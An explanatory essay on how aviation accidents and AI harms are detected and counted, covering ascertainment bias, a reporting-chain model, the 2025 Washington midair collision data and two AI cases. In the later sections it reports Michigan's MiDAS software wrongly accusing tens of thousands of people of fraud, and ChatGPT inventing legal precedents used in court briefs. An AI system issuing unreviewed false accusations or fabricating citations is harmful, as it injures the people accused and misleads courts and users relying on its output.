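# How AI harms are detected and counted, compared with air crashes

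## Why is a fatal air crash almost always counted, and what must happen before an AI harm is?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed, or allegedly contributed, to harm or near harm. Examples include a face-recognition match that leads police to arrest the wrong person and a chatbot that encourages a user who is thinking about suicide. The AI Incident Database catalogues such events publicly. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began the work that led to it in late 2018, borrowing the idea from industries that study their own failures systematically, such as aviation and nuclear power (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). Companies and governments were supposed to contribute their own records, but McGregor writes that, eight years on, this has not happened in the way the founders hoped.

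A fatal airline crash is almost certain to be recorded. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 12 fatal airliner accidents for 2025, and readers can take that as very nearly the total. An AI harm is recorded only if someone notices it, connects it with an AI system, and tells someone outside the company. Harms can be missed at each step, so a list of AI incidents can't be treated as a nearly complete count.

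### What makes a fatal crash hard to miss

When an airliner flies, staff at both airports expect it, and there is a list of the people on board. If it doesn't arrive, controllers, the airline and the waiting families all find out within hours. A crash usually leaves wreckage, often where witnesses can see it.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* also requires the operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident, or when an aircraft is overdue and the operator believes it has had an accident. The duty can therefore apply before anyone has found the wreckage. The notice must give the number of people aboard, killed and seriously injured, as far as the operator knows them. The operator must file a written report within 10 days, or after 7 days if the aircraft is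 still missing. It must also preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders and the maintenance records. Until the NTSB takes custody, people may move wreckage only to free the injured or trapped, to prevent further damage or to protect the public.

Congress has also charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, and its investigators are on call day and night. The agency has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Most of these investigations are modest. In 2025 the agency issued 1,357 aviation reports but sent investigators out only 166 times. Other countries have similar bodies because Annex 13 to the international civil aviation convention requires each state to set up an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026),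 a summary from the pilots' federation IFALPA, says a preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one as soon as possible and within 12 months.

These arrangements overlap a great deal, which is much of the reason fatal crashes are almost always counted. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five parties could each raise the alarm about a lost airliner, and that each has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing to. All five would then fail together once in 100,000 crashes. Real observers are not independent, since a crash in a remote ocean can go unseen by several of them at once, but a crash still goes unknown only if every one of them fails.

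### What counts as an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines an accident in Annex 13. SKYbrary's *Accident*, a page in an online safety reference, reproduces the text. For an aircraft with people on board, an accident is an occurrence associated with its operation, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left, in which at least one of these holds:

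- someone suffers a fatal or serious injury from being in the aircraft, from contact with any part of it or from its jet blast;
- the aircraft suffers damage or structural failure that impairs its strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally need major repair;
- the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

The first condition excludes natural deaths, self-inflicted injuries, injuries inflicted by other people, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the passenger and crew areas. An injury counts as fatal if the person dies within 30 days of the accident, a limit that ICAO adopted "for statistical uniformity only". The US definition is much the same, including the 30-day limit, and defines "serious injury" by checkable criteria, such as more than 48 hours in hospital or most kinds of broken bone.

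None of the three conditions requires a known cause. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished in 2014 with 239 people aboard, and it is counted under the third condition. A piece of its wing washed up on Réunion in 2015, but searchers have never located the main wreckage or the recorders, and investigators have never determined the cause (Air Data News, *MH370 search yields no new clues twelve years after Boeing 777 disappearance*). The latest seabed search ended in January 2026 with no confirmed wreckage found (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Flight 370 is an extreme case, but aviation counts many crashes that it has not explained. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators have released final reports for only about 41 percent of the fatal airline accidents of 2020 to 2024, though that share will rise because some of the inquiries were little more than a year old at the time.

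Unlike an air crash, an AI harm can be counted only after someone has explained part of it. If a patient gets the wrong treatment and nobody works out that a software recommendation was behind it, the hospital may record the case as a medical error, but it will not appear on any list of AI incidents.

### Where the claim about aviation stops

The main reason to think nearly all airline deaths are counted is the mechanism just described. *Data Source and Accuracy Statements*, an appendix to US transport statistics from the early 2000s, states that counts of aviation deaths and serious injuries should be "extremely accurate", but gives no measured error rate. That expectation is reasonable for airliners, but much less so for small aircraft and small accidents.

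In a gear-up landing, a pilot forgets to lower the wheels and lands on the aircraft's belly. *The cost of non-accidents*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), counted 159 of these landings in the aviation regulator's preliminary reports for 2016. Fewer than 10 percent reached the NTSB's accident database. Hardly anyone gets hurt in such landings, and the US definition of "substantial damage" excludes bent propellers, dented skin, damaged landing gear and damage to a single engine. A landing may therefore not officially count as an accident even if the repair costs so much that the owner scraps the aircraft.

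That gap comes from the definition, and the regulator knew about the landings. Even in aviation, though, minor accidents can also go uncounted because the regulator doesn't know about them. Aviation Consumer's *The $60K Slide* reports that some pilots who land gear-up tell neither the NTSB nor their insurer because they fear enforcement action. The magazine Flying notes that pilots sometimes do damage that qualifies as an accident without noticing, and it is found only at a later pre-flight inspection.

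Deaths can also go unrecorded. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared four Norwegian registers of fatal injuries at work and found strong indications that both the administrative and the insurance registers had missed cases. Fatal airline crashes are counted more reliably because, in addition to the deaths, there is an expected arrival, a passenger list and an agency ready to receive the report.

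### Four terms

Ascertainment is the process by which an event comes to be counted as a case. Underreporting is one way this process can fail, in which someone notices the event but does not report it. A pilot who lands with the landing gear up and tells no one is underreporting. If a pilot has not yet seen the damage to the aircraft, the accident is also missing from the statistics, but not because of underreporting. The difference matters for policy because a legal duty to report can only affect people who know they have something to report.

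Sensitivity is the share of true events that a detection system finds. Measuring it requires a separate count or estimate of the true events, and the result depends on which one is used. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* linked four administrative databases and compared them with the cyclists' own reports. Against those reports, the linked records had a sensitivity of 63.1 percent for all crashes and 40 percent for collisions. Against a statistical estimate of the total, which included crashes that no source had caught, the same records were 73.7 percent complete for all crashes and 83.3 percent complete for collisions. The two results for collisions differ by a factor of two, even though a victim can hardly fail to notice a collision.

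Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, call it "the opportunity for harm to occur". In aviation it means flights, hours or miles, and US airlines report all of theirs. An accident count without exposure is a poor measure of danger. The world had 140 airliner accidents in 2024 and 101 in 2025, but we can't tell whether flying became safer without knowing how much flying there was in each year. Mengesha and colleagues point out that for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public.

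### The reporting chain

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel. Its first four filters make up the reporting chain:

1. Detection: someone notices the harm.
2. Attribution: someone judges that an AI system contributed to it.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.

Two more filters depend on the database. Its editors or software have to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The gear-up landings weren't counted as accidents because they didn't fit the definition.

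A harm must get through every stage, so the chance that it ends up in the count is a product:

P(counted) = P(detected) × P(attributed, given detected) × P(recorded, given detected and attributed) × P(disclosed, given all three)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds even if the stages are not independent. Each factor must refer only to the harms that got through the earlier stages, and those are unlikely to be typical. A harm obvious enough for someone to notice is probably also easier to trace, so the second factor should be the share of noticed harms that an expert could trace to AI, not the share of all harms. The stages can also occur in a different order. For example, a company's logs may contain a harmful conversation long before anyone notices the harm. The product is the same in any order, although the individual factors change.

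All the numbers in the following table are invented. They show only how the arithmetic behaves.

| Stage | AI harm: chance of passing | Left out of 100 | Fatal airline crash: chance of passing | Left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 50 | 0.999 | 99.9 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 20 | 0.999 | 99.8 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 10 | 0.999 | 99.7 |
| Disclosure | 0.3 | 3 | 0.999 | 99.6 |

For the AI harm, the chance of passing all four stages is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, so three such harms in 100 are counted. No single stage looks hopeless, because an official who examined any one of them would see it work 30% to 50% of the time.

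Of the 97 missing harms, 50 were never noticed, and another 30 were noticed by people who had no idea that AI was involved. Only 7 were lost at disclosure, although it has the worst pass rate of any stage. Perfecting disclosure would raise the count from 3 to 10, more than perfecting any other single stage would, but 90 harms would still be missing.

A fatal air crash passes easily through each stage. Detecting it takes no special effort, and attributing it requires no difficult judgement because the aircraft's involvement is obvious. The law and a standing agency take care of the remaining stages. For AI harms, incentives can work against the last two stages. McGregor observes that a company's detailed and honest account of a harm may become evidence against it in a lawsuit. The people best placed to understand a failure therefore have a reason not to document it.

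Estimating the real number of harms from the recorded number requires knowing all four probabilities, and errors in them multiply too. With the invented figures, 3 recorded harms divided by 0.03 gives 100 real ones. But if each figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product could be anywhere between about 0.006 and 0.15, and the real number of harms anywhere between about 20 and 500. The 3 records do establish a minimum of 3 real harms, provided that the entries are genuine and nobody has entered the same event twice.

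### Why comparisons suffer as well as totals

Some kinds of AI harm are more likely to be counted than others. If every kind had the same 3 percent chance, the record would be far too small but its proportions would be roughly right. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include harms that are sudden, dramatic, plainly due to AI and suffered by vocal English-speaking victims. For example, a US chatbot produces something shocking, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a public statement. Their example of a harm likely to be missed is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. They write that the biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively".

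In another invented example, the chatbot scandals have chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to about a 0.58 chance of being counted, while the chance for unfair credit decisions is still 0.03. If 100 scandals and 1,000 unfair credit decisions occur, about 58 scandals and 30 credit decisions will be recorded. The scandals will then look almost twice as common as the credit decisions, which are actually ten times as common. In general, the ratio between two recorded counts equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two chances of being counted, so it is right only when those chances are equal.

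This distortion is called ascertainment bias, and older fields than AI have measured it. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers of injuries at work. Together the registers held 82,949 separate injuries, and an estimated 13,522 more were in neither. Estimated under-reporting was 50 percent higher among workers in precarious jobs than among those in standard employment, so comparing the two groups using only the registers would have made precarious work look safer than it was.

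Comparisons over time have the same weakness. A raw count of AI incidents, as Mengesha and colleagues stress, mixes together how much people use the systems, how often that use does harm and how likely a harm is to reach the record:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × P(counted)

A rise in any one of the three raises the count. If newspapers took more interest in AI and the chance of disclosure in the invented example rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the count would double even if no more people were harmed. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing trends, on the reasoning that a stable bias cancels out between two periods, but the analyst must then show that the bias was stable.

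## How does aviation find dangerous events that cause no crash?

Most dangerous flights end in a normal landing. Two aircraft pass too close, or a crew descends too fast and corrects it in time, and the passengers get off without knowing. Because these events leave no wreckage or overdue aircraft, airlines and regulators have built other ways to find them, though each method misses some.

In April 2024, a pilot reported a close encounter with a helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The airliner was descending along the Potomac River towards the airport when its collision-avoidance system sounded an alert and displayed a helicopter about 300 feet below. As the airliner passed over the helicopter, the crew received a second alert to keep their vertical speed within a safe range. They did so and landed normally. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and no controller had warned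 the crew about it. The pilot's account appears in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the accident report on a collision nine months later between an airliner and an Army helicopter at the same airport.

### What each source records of one close pass

The pilot had described the event to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, set it up with NASA in 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all file reports. NASA administers the system to keep reporters' names confidential, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. Analysts merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details and put the result in a public database. A written report can include things that no instrument measures. This pilot explained that the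 crew hadn't known about the helicopter and suggested timing arrivals to avoid helicopter traffic.

Airlines run a similar scheme for their own staff, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee of management, union and FAA representatives reviews the reports and looks for corrective action. Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, but the committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, alcohol or a deliberate violation. Air traffic controllers have a version called the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). Neither programme makes its reports public.

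All three schemes depend on someone noticing the danger and then reporting it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy's testimony to Congress, cites research in which pilots who don't report commonly give as reasons the effort, fear of consequences and a belief that nothing will change. Their failure to report is underreporting in the strict sense. The helicopter's crew, however, may have nothing to report, because if only the airliner carries a collision-avoidance system, they may never learn that they set off an alarm.

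Flight recorders collect data whether or not anyone reports an event. In flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely copies recorder data from ordinary flights, and software checks it for anything outside set limits, such as an approach flown too fast. For the April 2024 flight, the data should include the second alert, the airliner's height and the change in its descent, but it would not show which helicopter was below or that the controller had given no warning.

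Collision alerts are another source. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues two kinds. A traffic advisory is a spoken "Traffic, traffic", which prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them how to control their climb or descent to stay clear of it, and the instruction about vertical speed in April 2024 was one of these. According to the NTSB, nearly all flights in the industry's shared data record resolution advisories, but only about 42 percent record traffic advisories. Ground receivers can also pick up resolution advisories directly, and they picked up 366 within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National between April 2023 and March 2025. Analysts could later confidently identify which aircraft had triggered the advisory in only 123 of these cases.

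Ascertainment bias can affect automatic systems such as TCAS as easily as voluntary ones. To limit nuisance alarms, TCAS's designers made it withhold resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent. At Reagan National, a helicopter route ran close beneath the approach paths, where airliners were often already below 900 feet, so counts of resolution advisories probably missed a larger share of close passes there than elsewhere. From February 2020 to February 2025, the airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, but this lower rate is not good evidence that it was safer.

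Radar data can reveal when two aircraft flew too close together, even if no one aboard noticed. Near an airport, controllers must normally keep aircraft on instrument flight plans at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and software can search the data for pairs that came closer. One FAA system, Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), examines every pair within 8.33 nautical miles. It scores each pair by current distance, projected closest distance and closing speed, then sends the riskiest encounters to human reviewers.

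Radar data from the April 2024 event should show the helicopter's altitude and its distance from the airliner, but not whether the helicopter's pilot had the airliner in sight. Under an arrangement called visual separation, a controller may let a pilot who can see another aircraft take responsibility for avoiding it. The FAA sets no minimum distance for this, so the same radar tracks could come from a near disaster or from a permitted and uneventful pass.

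Finally, an airline can put trained observers in the cockpit. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), they ride along on a sample of ordinary flights and note the hazards the crew meet, the mistakes the crew make and how the crew handle both. An observer could have recorded whether the pilots looked outside after the first alert. The airline also knows how many flights it observed, the exposure figure that voluntary reports lack. But observers can cover only a small share of flights, so they would probably have missed this one. Crews may also fly more carefully when someone is watching.

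### Did automatic detection raise the counts?

If people overlook or hide events, the recorded number should rise once software is used to detect them. One way to test this is with the FAA's count of "operational errors", in which a controller lets aircraft get too close together.

For years, nearly 300 control towers and approach-control facilities relied on controllers to report their own errors. At the approach-control facility for Dallas/Fort Worth, whistleblowers alleged that managers were covering errors up. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General substantiated this in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008). An earlier investigation had found that supervisors took controllers' word for what happened instead of replaying the radar and voice recordings. After that, managers did replay the recordings, but between November 2005 and July 2007 they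 misclassified 62 events, 15 of which were serious operational errors. They attributed 39 of the events to pilot error and labeled the other 23 non-events.

The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. The managers often chose readings that showed enough separation between aircraft instead of those from the sensor that fed the controller's screen.

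People had detected these events, but most of the losses in the reporting chain came at attribution, and many events appeared in the statistics under the wrong cause. The inspectors also found that from March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 events that Dallas/Fort Worth blamed on pilots (25 percent) should have counted as controllers' errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3 percent) at other approach-control facilities. Thirty-two events is a small sample, but the gap is too large to explain by chance. The inspectors concluded that the misclassification was intentional, though they could not establish a specific motive. They noted that the manager responsible for checking the classifications reported to bosses who had an interest in a low count of controllers' errors.

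They recommended taking that job away from local management and speeding up the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP), software that uses radar data to detect when aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. Soon afterwards, the national count of operational errors rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting through ATSAP and TARP.

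The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) found that part of the increase in errors was real. The centres that handle high-altitude traffic had used automatic detection for years, so better reporting should have made little difference to their counts, yet their errors rose 39 percent, from 353 to 489. Another 147 of the additional errors nationwide came from a change in classification. A waiver had let aircraft landing side by side in Southern California fly closer together than normal, and when the FAA's safety oversight office revoked it, the office reclassified those landings as errors.

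Outside the high-altitude centres, which already had automatic detection, the count rose from 881 to 1,398, or 59 percent. Without the 147 reclassified landings, the rise was 42 percent, only slightly more than at the high-altitude centres. This rough comparison gives little sign that new detection or reporting drove the increase, although real errors may have grown at different rates in the two kinds of facility. It is also a poor test of TARP, because the FAA dates both the software's implementation and new reporting rules to January 2012.

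Judging by the expected number of alerts, TARP could have had a large effect. FAA staff expected 600 to 900 TARP alerts to need review every day, according to AINonline's *DOT Report* (2013). That is at least 219,000 a year, while the FAA counted only 1,895 operational errors in fiscal year 2011. But an alert shows only a possible loss of separation, so these figures can't be used to calculate how many errors the FAA had been missing. The FAA investigated only cases in which aircraft had kept less than 70 percent of the required distance. It had also given the work to 16 people in three regional offices, when at least 300 had previously done it part-time at individual facilities. With so few reviewers, the recorded count could stay low even if the software found many events.

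False alarms add to the workload. Control towers have a separate system that warns controllers of conflicts as they develop. Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007) examined 607 of its alerts, and Homendy, citing their work, puts the share of nuisance alerts at 81 to 87 percent. The positive predictive value, or the share of flagged events that are real, would then be only 13 to 19 percent. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises sensitivity but leaves people with more false alarms to sort through.

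The DOT Office of Inspector General found more direct evidence that the official count was incomplete. About half of the events that controllers reported confidentially through ATSAP were missing from the FAA's official database. Some of these were hazards rather than losses of separation, so the finding doesn't mean that the FAA missed half of all errors.

### The NASA pilot survey

Between April 2001 and December 2004, NASA surveyed pilots to measure how often safety-related events happened across US aviation and whether they were becoming more common. The project, called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), grew out of a White House commission's call to cut the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. NASA also planned to survey controllers, mechanics and flight attendants but never did. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National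 Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) puts the total at 29,882 pilots, of whom 25,105 took the airline survey and 4,777 took a shorter-lived survey of general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

The project team drew pilots from the FAA's database of licence holders. Each received a letter and then a telephone call from a trained interviewer. The interviewer asked how many hours and flights the pilot had flown during a recent period, and how many times each event on a long list had happened in that time. This period varied between 30 and 90 days at first, but after March 2002 the team fixed it at 60 days.

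Flight hours were the denominator for event rates. If a hypothetical group of 1,000 pilots flew a total of 100,000 hours in 60 days and reported 20 bird strikes, the rate would be 20 per 100,000 hours. Voluntary reports can't give such a rate, because nobody knows how many hours were flown by everyone who might have reported.

The Associated Press asked for the survey's results under the Freedom of Information Act, and NASA refused. NASA wrote that release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines and other companies whose pilots had taken part. The Associated Press then reported, from an unnamed source, that the pilots' answers contained "at least twice as many" bird strikes, near collisions in the air and runway incursions as official monitoring had recorded. (In a runway incursion, an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when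 it should not be.) At a congressional hearing, NASA's administrator disowned the wording of the refusal but said the data probably contained confidential commercial information, and warned that nobody had peer-reviewed the survey. AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009) recounts the dispute. NASA began releasing edited data in December 2007 and asked the National Research Council to assess the project.

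The council's committee approved of the general approach because sample surveys are an accepted way to estimate unrecorded events. But it found serious problems in how NASA had carried it out, starting with the sample. The airline survey included only pilots with a flight engineer's certificate, a qualification for a job that most modern airliners don't have. These pilots tended to be senior and fly large aircraft, so the survey over-represented wide-body jets and under-represented small aircraft.

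The questions were also too broad. Pilots in the airline survey reported on "commercial" flying, and some evidently counted business jets, because they had flown only Learjets or Gulfstreams. The survey combined events from very different kinds of flying, with no way to separate them afterwards. The National Research Council calculated that between 1989 and 2008, commuter and charter flying under looser rules had a fatal accident rate more than 33 times that of scheduled airlines. A change in the mix of flying could therefore look like a change in safety.

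Some questions also asked for facts that pilots could not have known. If an accessory or the engine's control computer fails, a pilot may see every sign of an engine failure even though the engine itself is sound. The airline's mechanics later find the cause, but the pilot often doesn't learn of it. A survey of pilots would then show more engine failures than the FAA's records even if the FAA had missed none. The NAOMS team had nevertheless compared the two and inferred that the FAA was under-reporting engine failures, and the press repeated the claim.

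The pilots' answers were often doubtful. A substantial share of the event counts and flight hours were implausibly large, and unusually many numbers ended in 0 or 5. The National Research Council thought logbooks would have helped pilots give accurate hours and keep their answers within the recall period. A pilot who mistakenly places a four-month-old bird strike in the past 60 days inflates the rate. To protect pilots' identities, NASA also grouped the results by year, which hid any changes within a year.

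Double counting can also distort this kind of survey. If two airliners with two pilots each nearly collide, four people can truthfully report the same event. The rate per flight hour still fairly measures how often a flight is involved in a near collision, because both pilots on each aircraft also report their hours. But to count near collisions, an analyst must correct for the second aircraft as well as the second pilot on each one. Correcting only for the second pilot would double the total. That error could produce a two-to-one ratio between a survey and an official count, although there is no evidence that the reported figure arose this way.

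The committee, which had seen only the edited data, concluded that nobody should use them to calculate rates or trends. The press report of "at least twice as many" events therefore cannot be used to estimate how many the official systems missed. Those systems may well have missed more than half, but broader definitions, a skewed sample and faulty memory could also explain the higher count.

### What was already on record before the Washington collision

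On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter struck a regional jet about to land at Reagan National, at an altitude of about 278 feet. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS had given a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory because the jet was already too low.

In the days and weeks that followed, a programme that pools safety data from the FAA and the industry searched radar records it already had. It found that between October 2021 and December 2024, an airliner and a helicopter had come within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times. In 85 of these encounters, all involving arriving airliners, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings in that period, so there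 were about 16 encounters per 1,000 takeoffs and landings, and about 9 of the closer ones per 100,000.

The NTSB also collected data from the other sources on encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The yearly averages below make its figures comparable.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Confidential reports of close calls | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
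| ATSAP | Controllers' confidential reports of close calls | January 2011–August 2023 | 2.1 |
| Mandatory reports | Close calls that controllers had to report | March 2013–March 2024 | 8.2 |
| ASAP | Airline pilots' reports of close calls | February 2020–October 2024 | 17.9 |
| Flight recorders | Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | About 20 |
| Radar | Within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | About 26 |
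| Flight recorders | Traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | About 1,330 |
| Radar | Within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | About 4,680 |

The highest figure is some 5,000 times the lowest, and much of that difference comes from definitions. Many of the 4,680 yearly encounters may have been ordinary passes under visual separation, so they can't all be counted as near collisions that pilots failed to report. Nobody has matched the 18 yearly ASAP reports to the 26 closest radar encounters event by event, and some of the reports may concern other encounters, so we can't conclude that pilots reported about 70 percent of the closest ones. The radar totals also depended on the method. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the initial and later estimates of close encounters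 conflicted. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter.

The figure for traffic advisories is certainly too low, because about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them. If those aircraft met helicopters as often as the others did, the true number was about twice as high.

Several sources pointed to the same hazard, but the organisations involved did not combine the evidence. ARIA sent reviewers 874 encounters from the area between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes time after the accident, and they classified none as a near midair collision. Homendy's testimony describes the reviews as subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout the period, and another FAA radar system held data on an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two helicopter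 routes. The FAA had not used that system to track close encounters before the accident.

The airline and the Army each had only some of the relevant data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and TCAS data but had no access to the FAA's radar data on close encounters. The Army did not routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters. Its near-miss system held 24 reports from October 2019 to February 2025, none from near Reagan National. Radar data examined after the accident showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights over about a year had exceeded the permitted altitude at least once on the stretch of route where the aircraft collided. Even at the permitted 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner descending normally to the runway the jet was using.

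Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without any of this analysis. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The FAA did not adopt the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground. The NTSB's report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes in its finding of probable cause the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and tell the operators involved while the data still exist. The FAA removed the stretch of route from its charts on March 14, 2025, six weeks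 after the collision.

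## Which AI harms go unnoticed, and why?

Software can find close passes in radar data because it has the positions of both aircraft and a rule for how far apart they should be. Similarly, to notice a harm, people must see what happened and have some idea of what should have happened instead. With AI, often nobody has both pieces of information, and sometimes the only person who does would rather keep quiet.

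Some AI harms are never counted because nobody detects them. The documented cases are a skewed sample, since somebody eventually noticed each of them. The typical undetected harm is probably harder to notice than those cases were.

### False fraud findings in Michigan

A silent error is a wrong output that looks normal, so people use it without noticing the mistake. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency acted on tens of thousands of silent errors from new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it used to check benefit claims and catch fraud. The state was short of money after the 2008 recession, and its auditor had found that the agency might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

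MiDAS could issue fraud accusations and repayment demands without staff reviewing the case. The agency had not published how the system worked when Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* appeared, but lawsuits alleged that MiDAS relied on bad assumptions. For example, if an employer said that a worker had quit, the system treated this as true, even when the employer had laid the worker off.

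Inside the agency, a false accusation looked just like a true one. Both produced a debt and a penalty of 400 percent, and an account in the records of the Maryland General Assembly describes the proceeds as a windfall. The people falsely accused knew they had not committed fraud, but each knew only about their own case. The state auditor concluded that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Meanwhile the state took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes.

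Lawyers for the unemployed eventually noticed a sharp rise in appeals. When they challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence. In August 2015, after nearly two years, the agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

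Even then nobody knew how many findings were wrong. After a congressman asked for a review, the state rechecked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and found that 93 percent of the software's decisions were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the full results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Appeals had settled 4,955 cases, and the agency rechecked another 62,784 that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 of the rechecked findings, or 70 percent. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reported.

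Counting only successful appeals would have found at most 4,955 false accusations and missed about 44,000. The state could correct the count only because it still had a record of every accusation to review.

In most of the reversed cases that these figures count as "wrong", people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. Carr's 93 percent error rate comes from the partial review, and the full review produced lower figures. The 44 percent figure suggests that having a person in the process was weak protection, although the software may have sent investigators a different mix of cases from the ones it decided alone.

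### Invented citations, in court and in science

When a lawyer cites a precedent that an AI system made up, the opposing lawyer's job is to find fault with it, and either that lawyer or the judge can look the case up in minutes. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief was full of cases invented by ChatGPT (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a later foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant called them formatting errors and cited more invented cases in reply, and the papers eventually contained 23.

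Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With some exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that no judge mentioned.

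The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in a fourth quarter that was less than eight weeks old. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but some of the decline is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The database has 1,390 decisions from 2026 and 944 from earlier years, but it had only 712 in total at the end of 2025. He has apparently found more than 200 older decisions since then, and will probably find more from the latest quarters too.

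The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The quickest check, looking up whether the cited case exists, doesn't catch a false quotation from a real case.

The people who are supposed to catch an error sometimes make it themselves. Charlotin lists a Georgia criminal case in which both the prosecutor and the judge used invented precedents, and the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order.

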